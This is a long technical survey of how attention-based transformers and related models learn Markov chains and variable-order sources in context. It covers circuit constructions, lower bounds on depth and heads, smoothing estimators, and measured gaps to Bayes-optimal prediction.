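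Rajaraman and colleagues state that an attention-only transformer with one head per layer needs log₂(m + 1) layers, rounded up, to learn a Markov chain of order m in context. That number appears to omit the final layer, which does the matching. It would give one layer at order 1 and three at order 7, which contradicts a lower bound in the same paper. Including the matching layer gives two layers at order 1, three at order 3 and four at order 7. The depth still grows only logarithmically with the order, which is their main point.

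### Packing several tokens into one vector

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that three layers with one head each are enough for Markov chains of any order. A single head can only output a weighted average, so its weights must preserve the order of the tokens. They do this by doubling with each step back, which requires the head's score to be the distance times ln 2 inside the window and very low outside it.

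For a context of two tokens, the newer one gets weight 1 and the older one gets weight 2. With coordinates for A, B and C, the context B A becomes (1, 2, 0), while A B becomes (2, 1, 0). The softmax divides both vectors by 3, which doesn't matter here. Because every whole number has a unique binary representation, the coordinates determine which token was at each position.

Matching these packed vectors by dot product doesn't work, as the example sequence shows. The query at position 8 is (1, 2, 0), and the exact match is at position 4:

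| Context before the position | Positions | Packed vector | Dot product with (1, 2, 0) | Dot product at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B A | 4 | (1, 2, 0) | 5 | 1.00 |
| B B | 8 | (0, 3, 0) | 6 | 0.89 |
| A B | 3 and 7 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 0.80 |
| A C | 5 | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.40 |
| C A | 6 | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 0.20 |

A head that used the raw dot product would attend most to position 8 and predict A instead of C, because (0, 3, 0) is a longer vector. Rescaling all the vectors to length 1 fixes this, because the dot product is then largest only when two vectors point in the same direction. Packed vectors for contexts of the same length have the same coordinate sum, so two that point in the same direction must be identical.

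Layer normalization can do the rescaling if the network stores each vector together with its negative. The combined vector has a mean of zero and a standard deviation proportional to the original vector's length, so dividing by the standard deviation gives every vector the same length.

This design needs a third layer because the network needs two packed vectors at each position. The query uses the last m tokens including the current one, and the key uses the m tokens before the current one. One head produces one average, so the first two layers compute one vector each and the third layer compares them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) points out that two heads in the first layer can compute both vectors at once, which saves a layer.

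### Two layers with one head each

*What One Cannot, Two Can* then removes the second head as well. The two packed vectors overlap in all but one token each, so an MLP can compute one from the other. This construction uses powers of 3. Let v be the sum in which the token i steps back has weight 3^i, for i from 1 to m, and let u be the sum for the last m tokens including the current one, with weights from 1 to 3^(m−1). Before any rescaling,

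u = v − 3^m × (token m steps back) + (current token).

The attention head computes v, and the current token is already in the residual stream. The MLP has to identify the oldest token from v. This is possible because the oldest token always has more than two thirds of the total weight, so only its coordinate exceeds one half. After a suitable shift, a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, can filter out the other coordinates, and layer normalization brings the result to a standard size.

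At position 8 of the example, the two previous tokens are both B, so v = (0, 3 + 9, 0) = (0, 12, 0). Removing 9 for the oldest B and adding 1 for the current A gives u = (1, 3, 0). At position 4, the two previous tokens are A and B, so v = (3, 9, 0). This is three times u, so the two vectors match after rescaling, and the second layer attends to the C at position 4.

The number of parameters in this construction doesn't depend on the order. For three states and 100 tokens it is 6,132, compared with 8,778 for the three-layer version. Both proofs replace the final softmax with a ReLU, so the network can output the averaged frequencies directly as probabilities.

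Using fewer heads requires more numerical precision. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that about log T + m bits per parameter are enough for an error of about 1/T, and the two-layer construction has the same requirement. The precision is needed because the newest token has the smallest weight in the packed vector. For example, if one context is eight A's and another differs only in its newest token, then with powers of 2 their rescaled dot product is about 0.000008 below that of an exact match. The second layer would have to multiply its scores by about 600,000 to give the exact match 100 times the weight of the near miss, whereas a factor of 44 is enough at order 2. With powers of 3, the difference at order 8 is about 0.00000005, roughly the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1.

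With one copying head per token, each mismatched token lowers the score by s, so s = 4.6 gives the same 100-to-1 preference at any order. The packed constructions show that one head can represent long contexts, but they would be fragile in practice at high orders. Training only requires a low average loss, so a trained network could still do well despite some confusion between similar contexts.

### Lower bounds without MLPs and layer normalization

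Rajaraman and colleagues ask how far attention-only transformers can go without these nonlinear operations. They assume that attention in every layer except the last depends only on position, and they require the last layer to give its highest attention exactly to the positions where all m tokens match. Let H₁, H₂ and so on be the numbers of heads in the layers before the last. Such a transformer is impossible if

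(H₁ + 1) × (H₂ + 1) × ... ≤ m − 2.

Roughly, each layer lets a position combine its own information with that of H others, so the number of tokens it can track multiplies with each layer. With two layers, the first therefore needs at least m − 2 heads, close to the m heads in the direct construction. With one head per layer, the depth must exceed 1 + log₂(m − 2), so two layers are too few for order 4 or higher, and three are too few for order 6 or higher.

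The single-head transformers that learned chains of order 4 and 8 went beyond these limits, but they don't contradict the theorem because they had MLPs and layer normalization. The packed constructions also use, in their early layers, attention that depends only on position, which confirms that the nonlinear operations are enough to avoid the bound.

The assumption about attention is plausible for order 1. When Rajaraman and colleagues averaged the first-layer attention of a trained network over 100 sequences, it hardly varied with the tokens. It varied more at higher orders, so the assumption is less plausible where the bound matters most. The bound also applies to only one way of computing the estimator, and a network might use another. It also doesn't explain why the single-head networks of Edelman and colleagues failed at order 2, because it rules out nothing at that order. Training may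 not have found a solution, or the architecture may have a limit that nobody has proved.

### What gradient descent finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never reach them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent finds an induction head, but only for first-order chains in a much simplified model. The only trainable parameters are the first layer's scores for each distance and one number that scales the second layer's attention scores. The proof fixes the other weights at suitable values and assumes the MLP always gives the right output. Training first adjusts the distance scores, then freezes them and adjusts the scale. As sequences get longer, the loss approaches the optimum.

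At order 1, the packed vector contains a single token, so the theorem doesn't show whether training discovers the packing. The evidence that it does comes from an experiment in the same paper, which trained a two-layer, single-head transformer on chains of order 3. First-layer attention rose from one step back to three steps back and then fell to zero, as the packed construction requires. A head that copied only one earlier token would produce a quite different pattern. The second-layer attention also resembled the ideal pattern for matching whole contexts. Attention maps alone can't show that the MLP extracts the oldest token as the proof describes.

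*Unveiling Induction Heads*, by Chen, Sheen and co-authors, analyses training for longer contexts in a network with several heads and a feed-forward layer that selects the relevant tokens. According to Varre and colleagues, training proceeds in three separate stages, and the initial weights already make different heads attend to different earlier tokens. The network therefore starts with much of the division of labour in the direct construction. In ordinary training, the heads have to develop this division, and two of them may begin by copying the same token.

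### State-space models

The one-layer bounds depend on how attention works, and other architectures may avoid them. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) studies how Mamba learns Markov chains in context. Mamba is a state-space model, which processes a sequence from left to right and keeps a fixed-size summary instead of attending to every earlier position. Before each update to the summary, a short convolution mixes the current token with the few preceding ones.

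This convolution removes the obstacle in the argument about Alice and Bob, because it lets each position's contribution depend on its neighbours. In principle, a single layer could keep a V × V table of transition counts, add 1 to the right entry at each step, and read out the row for the current token. A convolution before the attention layer could give a transformer the same advantage.

The recurrent solution needs a table that grows exponentially with the order m. With V states, a full table has V^(m+1) entries, so three states require 9 entries at order 1 and 19,683 at order 8. The convolution would also have to span m + 1 tokens, unless further layers passed on the older ones. A transformer doesn't need such a table because it can search the sequence for earlier occurrences of the current context, but it has to keep all the earlier positions available.

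### Results by depth, heads and order

The table separates constructions, lower bounds and learning results. "Nonlinear" means MLPs and layer normalization with about log T + m bits of precision. "Fixed attention" means that attention before the last layer depends only on position.

| Result | Layers | Heads | Order | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, Sanford and colleagues | 1 | heads × dimension × bits grows at least in proportion to T | 1 | copying task, correct on every sequence |
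| Lower bound, Rajaraman and colleagues | 1 | heads + dimension grows at least like T / log T | 3 | error at most 1/(3T), about log T bits |
| One copying head per token, Varre and colleagues | 2 | m, then 1 | any m | attention only, large s |
| Doubling window, Rajaraman and colleagues | log₂(m + 1) rounded up, plus 1 for matching | 1 per layer | any m | attention only |
| Packed vectors, Rajaraman and colleagues | 3 | 1 per layer | any m | nonlinear |
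| Packed vectors, *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 2 | 2, then 1 | any m | nonlinear |
| Packed vectors with MLP reconstruction, *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 2 | 1 per layer | any m | nonlinear |
| Lower bound, Rajaraman and colleagues | 2 | at least m − 2 in the first layer | m | attention only, fixed attention, whole-context matching |
| Lower bound, Rajaraman and colleagues | more than 1 + log₂(m − 2) | 1 per layer | m ≥ 3 | attention only, fixed attention, whole-context matching |
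| Gradient descent, *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 2 | 1 per layer | 1 | reduced model, two-stage training, long sequences |

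## How close trained transformers come to the Bayes-optimal predictor

When the attention scores are large, the circuits described so far reproduce raw counts, which predict the next token poorly when the current context is rare. At higher orders, most of the V^m contexts are rare. With five states and order 2, a 64-token sequence contains 62 transitions spread over 25 contexts, about 2.5 per context. At order 4 there are 625 contexts, and the average falls below 0.1.

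Suppose the current context has occurred twice before, and its row of transition probabilities is drawn uniformly from all distributions over five states. With probability 10/21, the next token is one that has not yet followed this context, and raw counting gives that token a probability of zero. Even the best prediction gains little from two observations, with an expected loss of 1.52 nats, compared with 1.61 for a uniform guess and 1.28 for a predictor that knows the row.

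### Two ways to smooth sparse counts

Add-alpha smoothing, the Bayes-optimal method for independent Dirichlet rows, adds alpha to the count of every possible continuation.

Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a method from 1980, uses shorter contexts instead. For order 2, it predicts with

w₀ × unigram estimate + w₁ × bigram estimate + w₂ × trigram estimate,

where the three weights sum to 1 and stay the same for every prediction. Katz back-off, from 1987, uses a shorter context only when the longer one has never occurred.

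Which method works better depends on whether similar contexts have similar continuations. In English, many of the same nouns follow "of the" and "in the", so evidence about one phrase helps with the other. If the rows of the transition matrix are drawn independently, evidence from shorter contexts only adds noise.

### Soft context matching

D'Angelo and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can smooth in both ways. Their circuit is the one with a copying head for each earlier token, but with moderate attention scores and, optionally, a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the data. Let a(i) be the number of places, from 0 to m, in which the context before position i agrees with the current context. Each position from m + 1 onwards gets the weight e^(s × a(i)), and the BOS token gets the weight e^b. The output is

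P(next token is j) = (e^b / V + total weight of the positions holding j) / (e^b + total weight of all positions).

Without a BOS token, the terms with e^b disappear. The general version has a separate scale s for each of the m places.

In the sequence A B A C A B B A, the current context is B A. With e^s = 3 and no BOS token, the weights are:

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
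| Token | A | C | A | B | B | A |
| Agreements with B A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The weights add up to 18, so the output is 5/18 for A, 4/18 for B and 9/18 for C, or about 0.28, 0.22 and 0.50. The add-one trigram estimator gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50.

To see how this mixes context lengths, write 3 as 1 + 2. A position with two agreements then has the weight (1 + 2)² = 1 + 2 + 2 + 4. It contributes once to the plain token counts, once to the counts for each single matching token, and once to the counts for the full context:

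| Tokens that must match | Positions | Tokens there | Weight of each | Share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 to 8 | A, C, A, B, B, A | 1 | 6/18 |
| the last token, A | 4 and 6 | C, B | 2 | 4/18 |
| the one before it, B | 4 and 8 | C, A | 2 | 4/18 |
| both | 4 | C | 4 | 4/18 |

The result resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, with two differences. First, each context's weight depends on how many matches the sequence contains, so the full context gets more weight when it has occurred often. If it has never occurred, the prediction uses only the shorter contexts, as in back-off. Second, the mixture includes matches on the older token alone, which ordinary n-gram models don't use.

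The right scale depends on the sequence length. D'Angelo and colleagues treat the partial matches as pseudo-counts and choose s so that they average alpha per token. Assuming that all contexts are equally common and that contexts at different positions are independent, they obtain

e^s = 1 + V / ((1 + alpha × V^(m+1) / (T − m − 1))^(1/m) − 1).

For the eight-token example, this gives 2.96, which is why 3 worked well. For five states at order 2, it gives about 8 at 64 tokens and 85 at 1,024 tokens. They call the assumptions coarse for orders above 1.

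At order 1 the formula reduces to e^s = 1 + (T − 2) / (alpha × V). Soft matching then adds about alpha × V pseudo-counts in total, the same as the Bayes-optimal predictor, but divides them according to token frequencies instead of equally. At alpha = 1, a token that makes up half of a sequence over three states gets about 1.5 pseudo-counts instead of the optimal 1.

### Pseudo-counts from the beginning-of-sequence token

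The BOS token can supply the pseudo-counts exactly. In the construction by D'Angelo and colleagues, its vector has the entry 1/V for every token, so it matches every context equally and contributes a uniform distribution to the output. They set its weight to alpha × V times that of an exact match. As s grows large, the weight of partial matches becomes negligible and the output approaches the add-alpha estimator. In the example, the BOS token has the weight of three exact matches, which adds one count for each token. With the real match at position 4, C gets a probability of 2/4, and A and B get 1/4 each.

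If the current context has not appeared before, attention goes entirely to the BOS token and the prediction is uniform. As exact matches accumulate, they draw attention away from the BOS token at the right rate, so one setting works at every sequence length. With soft matching, the setting must change with length. For three states at order 1, the formula gives an e^s of about 4 after ten tokens and 34 after a hundred.

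The BOS token also lets an attention head pass on the number of matches. Attention weights always sum to 1, so a head that attends only to exact matches outputs the same frequencies after one match as after a hundred followed by the same token. A later layer that receives only those frequencies lacks the count needed to set the amount of smoothing. When the head also attends to the BOS token, that token's share of attention indicates how many matches there were.

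### Results under independent and hierarchical priors

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the theory on chains of order 2 with five states. They compared three kinds of model:

- The construction has fixed weights except for the scales in its second layer, which they either train or set by the formula.
- The trained counterpart has the same architecture, without MLPs, but training adjusts its weights.
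- The standard transformer has two layers, 64 dimensions, an MLP and layer normalization.

Training ran for a million steps of 32 sequences each. They measured the KL divergence from the true row to the prediction.

With independent rows at alpha = 1 and no BOS token, the construction with s = 100 performed like raw counting and did badly on short sequences. It approached the Bayes-optimal curve when s was adjusted to the sequence length using the formula, and the trained networks also approached that curve. With a BOS token, the construction came close to the optimum even at s = 100, and the trained networks again matched it. The paper plots these gaps but gives no numerical values.

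The hierarchical prior links the rows through a base distribution over tokens. Each one-token context gets a row drawn from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the base, and each two-token context gets a row drawn from one centred on the row for its most recent token. The rows for B A and C A are therefore both variations on the row for A. In the experiments, the parameter that controls how closely a row follows the distribution it is centred on is 5 at both levels.

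If the parent row were known, the best prediction would still have a simple formula, because the parent row would act as five pseudo-counts. Suppose C has probability 0.6 in the parent row and B A has occurred once, followed by C. The predicted probability of C is then (1 + 5 × 0.6) / (1 + 5), or about 0.67. But the parent rows and the base are unknown, and every transition in the sequence carries some information about them. Averaging over all the possibilities gives no simple formula, so the optimum has to be approximated numerically.

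Under this prior, D'Angelo and colleagues trained models at nine sequence lengths from 32 to 1,024, with three random seeds each. All three kinds of model performed about equally and clearly beat every add-alpha estimator with a fixed alpha. The construction had only two trainable numbers, the scales for the recent and the older token, so its matching performance is good evidence that soft matching accounts for most of the improvement.

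Beating add-alpha smoothing does not show that the networks are close to optimal, because add-alpha ignores the links between rows. The comparison does not include a tuned Jelinek–Mercer estimator or a numerical approximation of the optimum, either of which would be a harder test.

The learned scales fit the structure of the prior. They gave more weight to a match on the recent token than to a match on the older one, which is appropriate because contexts with the same recent token have the same parent. However, the construction cannot weight the matches ideally. A match on the older token multiplies a position's weight by the same factor whether or not the recent token also matches. Under the hierarchical prior, it should increase the weight only if the recent token matches, since otherwise the two contexts share only the base distribution. D'Angelo and colleagues leave the best scales as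 an open problem for both priors.

### Measured gaps on first-order chains

Edelman and colleagues report that their two-layer networks converge near the Bayes-optimal loss on chains of order 1, but they show this only in plots and don't give a number for the remaining gap. Their test loss is the KL divergence from the true row of the transition matrix, measured after the last of 100 tokens. With V states and T tokens, the best predictor's divergence is approximately V × (V − 1) / (2T) by a standard approximation, which is about 0.03 nats for three states and 100 tokens.

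The add-one bigram estimator, used as the reference, does not use the first token as evidence about the transition matrix. Because this token is drawn from the stationary distribution, it is more likely to be a state that the chain rarely leaves. For two states and uniformly drawn rows, the correct probability that the second token repeats the first is 0.59, while the add-one formula gives 0.5. The first token carries 0.13 nats of information about the matrix, so ignoring it adds at most 0.13 nats to the expected total loss, however long the sequence. Over 100 tokens, that is at most about 0.001 nats per prediction.

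Feder and Urbanke give numerical gaps in regret for sources whose rows share structure. Add-alpha counting is not optimal there, so they compute the optimum numerically. In two of their sources, each token stands for a pair of symbols, and the two symbols follow independent Markov chains. The table that assigns tokens to pairs is either the same in all sequences or hidden and redrawn for each one. In a third source, the rows are separate draws but share an unknown setting that determines how concentrated they are. Two values in a cell come from separate training runs:

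| Source | Measured | Gap with two layers (bits) | Gap with more layers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, fixed table, 64 tokens | largest gap | 0.124 | 0.044 and 0.049 (four layers) |
| Shared concentration, 64 tokens | largest gap | 0.087 | 0.037 and 0.041 (four layers) |
| Pairs, hidden table, 16 tokens | after 1,024 tokens | 0.105 and 0.096 | 0.002 in both runs (eight layers) |

The eight-layer networks also trained on four times as many sequences, so depth alone may not explain their advantage.

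With the hidden table, the two-layer networks had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 bits. The add-one bigram estimator, which treats the 16 tokens as an ordinary Markov chain, has a regret of 0.124 bits, and the lowest achievable regret is 0.038 bits. A network can thus nearly match the best row-by-row counting and still have more than three times the optimal regret.

Another of their sources is closer to the hierarchical prior. All 64 rows are variations on one unknown distribution of token frequencies, which differs between sequences. The eight-layer networks stayed within 0.007 bits of the optimum over the first 64 tokens at all four tested settings of the prior.

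The clearest sign of smoothing across rows comes from the network's predictions after a token's first appearance, when that token's row contains no counts. At one of these settings, after 64 tokens, these predictions were 0.793 bits better than a uniform guess. When the common distribution was uniform, so that other rows could not help, the gain was below 0.0005 bits.

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), transformers occasionally had a lower loss than the Bayesian predictor on a fixed set of 1,024 test sequences. This can happen by chance when the gap is small, because the Bayesian predictor is optimal only on average over all sequences. Feder and Urbanke reduce the noise in the measured gap by evaluating both predictors on the same sequences. They also show that, when the test sequences come from the full training prior, the expected gap equals the KL divergence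 from the Bayes-optimal prediction to the transformer's, which can't be negative on any sequence.

### What matching outputs shows about the algorithm

A small average gap over the training prior means that a network's predictions nearly match the optimal ones on typical sequences. It is weak evidence about how well the network predicts on rare sequences or under other priors, and it doesn't show how the network computes its predictions. In *From Markov to Laplace*, a one-layer Mamba model matched the add-alpha estimator on random Markov chains more closely than a two-layer transformer did. Two models can therefore approximate the same formula even if one searches the sequence for matches and the other updates a running summary.

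The same ambiguity exists within transformers. In the eight-token example, soft matching and BOS pseudo-counts give C the same probability and differ by only 0.03 on A and B. The two methods are easier to distinguish when the current context is new, because BOS pseudo-counts then give a uniform prediction, while soft matching favours the tokens that followed similar contexts.

D'Angelo and colleagues examined the networks' attention to tell the two methods apart. On independent rows, networks trained with a BOS token attended to exact matches and the BOS token, while those trained without it spread their attention over partial matches. On the hierarchical task, the networks attended to partial matches even though a BOS token was available. The method therefore depended on the prior as well as the architecture. The standard transformer showed the same pattern.

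This evidence is stronger for the models without MLPs, because their output is a linear function of what the attention heads collect, whereas an MLP in the standard transformer could still change the prediction. The networks trained without a BOS token began with first-layer heads that already copied the right tokens, so those runs show that training produces soft matching once the copying heads exist, but not that it would develop the whole circuit from scratch.

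D'Angelo and colleagues also prove a theorem that narrows the possible algorithms. The names of the states are arbitrary in these tasks, since swapping A and B throughout leaves the distribution of sequences unchanged. If the initial weights have the same symmetry and the first layer copies earlier tokens throughout training, idealized gradient descent preserves the symmetry. The second layer can then only test whether two tokens are equal, so it can't learn a special rule for A. But the theorem allows comparisons at different distances, such as between the current token and the one two steps before a candidate position, and it doesn't determine which comparisons the network learns or how much weight each gets.

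## When the model must infer which earlier tokens matter

In a chain of order m, the next token depends on the last m tokens in every sequence, so the first attention layer can always copy from the same distances. In ordinary text, the word that matters may be one or ten words back, depending on the sentence. Four variations on the Markov chain task make the relevant positions harder to find. They differ in what a network can learn once, during training, and what it must work out again for each sequence:

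| Task | Held in the weights | Inferred from the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dependency graph | which position each token depends on | transition matrix |
| Changing lag | transition matrix and possible lags | the lag |
| Mixture of lags | transition matrix and possible lags | how often each lag applies |
| Contexts of variable length | prior over contexts and their rows | which contexts matter, and the probabilities after each |

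### A fixed dependency graph

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, each position has at most one parent, an earlier position whose token it depends on. The parent positions are the same in every sequence, but the network has to learn them. The transition matrix, which gives the probabilities of a token given its parent, differs for each sequence. If every position's parent is the one just before it, this is the ordinary Markov chain task.

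Suppose instead that the tokens come in pairs, and the second token of each pair depends on the first. In the sequence B A A B A C A, the complete pairs are B A, A B and A C, and the last A begins a new pair. Counting within pairs gives B and C a probability of 1/2 each of being the next token. The bigram estimator also counts the step from the second token to the third, which belong to different pairs, so it gives A, B and C 1/3 each.

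The circuit for this task differs from a statistical induction head only in the first layer, where each position attends to its parent instead of its left neighbour. The second layer then averages the tokens whose parent matches the current token.

To see how training finds the parents, start with uniform attention in the first layer and a weak preference for matching tokens in the second. If position i attends slightly more to position j, the second layer will attend more to i whenever the current token equals the token at j. This improves the prediction if the token at i is a likely successor of the token at j. Nichani and colleagues show that the gradient favours position j in proportion to

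g(i, j) = average of [P(token at i, given the token at j) / overall frequency of the token at i] − 1.

P is the transition probability in the sequence's own matrix, and the average runs over sequences. When j is the parent of i, g equals the chi-squared mutual information between the tokens at i and j, a measure of dependence that is zero for independent variables. Every other earlier token is related to the token at i only through the parent. By the data processing inequality, these tokens can't carry more information about the token at i than the parent does, so the parent's score grows fastest. If a position has no parent, g is zero for all earlier positions and attention stays uniform.

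In a two-state example, half of the sequences repeat the current state with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. For an ordinary Markov chain, g is then 0.36 one step back, 0 two steps back and 0.13 three steps back. If all the sequences repeated the current state with probability 0.8, the formula would give 0.6 for the position's own token, more than for its parent. The proof excludes this case by requiring the average transition matrix to be uniform.

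Once the first layer has found the parents, a second stage of training sharpens the matching in the second layer. The loss then provably approaches its minimum as the effective sequence length grows. The effective length is the actual length divided by the largest number of childless positions in any one tree of the graph. If a single token is the parent of all the others, the effective length is about 1, because the sequence contains transitions from just one row of the matrix. The theorem also applies to transition matrices unlike those in training, provided that no transition is too rare, because the network counts transitions instead of recalling them.

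The proof covers a simplified model with two trainable matrices. When Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of a two-layer attention-only transformer, the first-layer scores still reproduced the graph, and this held for several different graphs. In experiments where positions had two or three parents, each first-layer head learned to attend to a different parent, but the proof doesn't explain how heads that start out alike come to differ.

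### A lag that changes from sequence to sequence

A fixed table of parents doesn't help if the dependencies differ between sequences. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) instead varies the graph and keeps the transition matrix fixed. All sequences share one matrix, which the network can store, but each sequence has its own lag. With lag k, the next token depends only on the token k steps before it, so a sequence with lag 3 consists of three independent, interleaved chains.

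Because the transition matrix is known, it's much easier for a network to test how well each lag explains the sequence than to count long contexts. Counting would treat the data as a higher-order chain and, with five states and lags up to 5, require a table of 15,625 entries.

Take a matrix that moves from A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.8, and gives every other transition a probability of 0.1. The sequence is A C B A C A, and the lag is either 1 or 2. The first two tokens provide the starting states, and the other four provide evidence:

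| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | B | A | C | A |
| Probability under lag 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability under lag 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Share for lag 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

A lag's share is the probability under that lag divided by the sum of the probabilities under all candidate lags. The average share over the four positions is 0.69 for lag 2 and 0.31 for lag 1. The network should therefore copy C, the token two steps before the next position, and predict A with probability 0.8.

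D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion construct a three-layer attention-only transformer that does this:

- The first layer computes the shares. Its attention scores are the logarithms of the transition probabilities, plus a large bonus for positions at a candidate lag. The softmax turns the logarithms back into probabilities and divides by their sum.
- The second layer averages the shares over the sequence.
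- The third layer attends to the positions that could determine the next token, one for each lag. Their scores are the average shares multiplied by a constant β. If β is large, the layer copies the token at the best lag, and the output matrix looks up that token's row.

They call this a selective induction head because it uses accumulated evidence to determine where to copy from, whereas an ordinary induction head looks for a matching token.

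The second layer needs several heads to use all the evidence, because neighbouring positions store the shares for different lags in overlapping slots. A single head that averaged over every position would mix the lags. With three consecutive lags, each head reads every third position, so three heads cover the whole sequence. One head alone still works but uses only about a third of the evidence. For two lags, a different construction uses all the evidence with one head.

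The average share differs from the likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of all the steps. A token with probability 0.8 under one lag and 0.001 under the other is 100 times stronger evidence than a token with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1. But the difference between the two lags' shares rises only from 0.78 to almost 1, so a few steps that mildly favour a lag can outweigh a step that is nearly impossible under it. On long sequences, the circuit still selects the most likely lag if the correct lag has the highest expected share. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion prove that this condition holds for two lags and in some other special cases, and support it with numerical checks in general.

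In their experiments with five states and 128 tokens, the construction matched the accuracy of choosing the maximum-likelihood lag. Trained three-layer transformers, including standard ones, did equally well. Two-layer transformers failed with every tested combination of one or three heads per layer, and using more than three layers didn't help. The attention maps in the first and third layers closely resembled the construction. The second layer differed somewhat, and trained networks with one head in that layer did better than the one-head construction, by a method the researchers couldn't interpret.

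The network has to recognize one of several known sources, much as it does with K memorized chains, but in this task the sources differ only in their lag.

### A mixture of lags

In the mixture transition distribution model, which Raftery introduced in 1985, a single sequence can use several lags. At each step, the chain picks a lag g from 1 to m with probability w(g), then draws the next token from the transition matrix row for the token g steps back. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) again uses one transition matrix for all sequences, but draws new mixture weights w for each. With five states and four lags, the model has 23 free parameters, compared with 2,500 for a general chain of order 4.

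The Bayes-optimal predictor averages the rows for the last m tokens, using the posterior mean of the mixture weights. No simple formula gives this mean, because any of the m lags could have produced each token. Mirror descent is a practical approximation. It multiplies each weight by the exponential of a step size η times the slope of the log-likelihood, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Starting from equal weights, one step gives

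w(g) = exp(η × m × total share for lag g) / sum of the same expression over all lags.

The shares are the same as before, and the total includes all positions after the first m. At each position, lag g's share is the probability that it produced the token, assuming all lags were equally likely beforehand.

The three layers also have much the same roles. The first computes the shares, the second averages them, and the third uses a softmax to turn the averages into attention weights. Here the attention weights are the estimates of w, so β must be moderate. Using averages instead of totals makes the step size proportional to 1/T. With a fixed step size, the largest weight would approach 1 as the sequence grew, even if the true mixture were 60–40. One head per layer is enough because this construction gives each lag its own slot.

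For the sequence A C B A C A and a uniform prior over the mixture, the Bayes-optimal weight for lag 2 is 0.68, while maximum likelihood gives 0.82. One mirror descent step with η = 1/3 gives 0.74. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that, at this step size, the estimate agrees with a linearized version of the Bayesian one when evidence is weak. If a single lag had produced the whole sequence, lag 2 would have a probability of 0.98 given the same tokens.

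Expectation–maximization, another standard method, would use the average shares directly as weights after one step, here 0.69 and 0.31. To do this, an attention layer would need the logarithms of the shares as scores, whereas the softmax already computes the exponential that mirror descent needs.

There is fairly detailed evidence that trained networks use this method. D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer networks on sequences with five states, three to five lags and up to 1,984 tokens. The networks were as accurate as one mirror descent step with the step size tuned for each length. Their attention maps resembled those of the construction, and the first layer's weights reproduced the transition matrix. Both the networks and the mirror descent estimator were close to the Bayes-optimal predictor on short sequences but fell behind it on longer ones.

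Five-layer networks performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent. D'Angelo and Flammarion compare only accuracy and don't claim that the networks compute those steps. Running mirror descent for more steps would not always help, because it eventually reaches the maximum-likelihood estimate, which predicts worse than the estimate from stopping early.

D'Angelo and Flammarion removed the final softmax and trained with squared error because the construction outputs probabilities instead of logits. They preferred this to adding MLPs, which would have made the intermediate steps harder to interpret.

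### Contexts of variable length

In a variable-order Markov chain, the most recent tokens determine how many previous tokens affect the next one. If the last token is A, for example, the next token may depend only on that A, but if the last token is B, the next may also depend on the token before B. The relevant contexts form a tree whose branches have different lengths. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) credits these models to Rissanen's work in the 1980s. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) gives a three-state example in which the next token can depend on up to five previous tokens, but one context contains only three.

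Context-tree weighting predicts such chains by averaging the predictions of all possible trees, using counts for every context up to a maximum length. Each tree's weight depends on a prior that penalizes larger trees and on how well the tree has predicted the sequence so far.

In the simplest case, there are two states and a maximum length of 1, so the model only has to infer whether the last token matters. The tree that separates the two contexts and the tree that ignores context each start with weight 1/2. In the sequence 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 0, three 1's follow the 0's, while three 0's and one 1 follow the 1's. If predictions are made by adding 1/2 to each count, the tree that separates the contexts gives the observed tokens a probability of 0.0122, compared with 0.0024 for the tree that ignores context. The weight of the first tree rises to 0.83, and the combined probability that the next token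 is 1 is 0.82.

Longer contexts use the same comparison repeatedly. Let K(s) be the probability that the counting estimator for context s gives to the tokens that followed s. For every context below the maximum length,

W(s) = 1/2 × K(s) + 1/2 × W(0s) × W(1s),

where 0s and 1s extend the context by one older token. At the maximum length, W(s) equals K(s). The first term treats s as long enough, and the second splits it further. With two states and a maximum length of 2, this gives a prior weight of 1/2 to ignoring context and 1/8 to each of the other four trees, in line with the general formula in *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011). At length 4 there are already 677 trees, but each new token changes the counts of only five contexts. The result is exactly Bayes-optimal if the chains come from this prior over trees and each row has a Dirichlet prior with alpha = 1/2.

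The soft context matching described earlier also mixes context lengths, but it can't adapt the mixture to how well each length has predicted. In the sequence 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0, the states 0 and 1 have as many successors as in the previous example, but the successors of 0 differ less from those of 1. Context-tree weighting therefore reduces the weight of the one-token context from 0.83 to 0.38. Soft matching with a fixed scale gives that context the same weight in both sequences, because the weight depends on the number of matches, not on what followed them. To imitate context-tree weighting exactly, a transformer would have to compare how well the shorter and longer contexts have predicted, much as the selective induction head compares lags.

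Zhou and co-authors studied transformers on variable-order context trees. In a related experiment, Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on three families of 64-state chains without revealing which family produced each sequence. The Bayes-optimal predictor weights the families by their posterior probabilities, as context-tree weighting does with trees. After four tokens, two-layer transformers were about 0.02 bits from the optimum in both training runs, while four-layer transformers were within 0.0052 bits in one run and 0.0025 bits in the other. Transformers can therefore approximate an average over a few kinds of source early in a sequence, which is much easier than averaging over hundreds of context trees.

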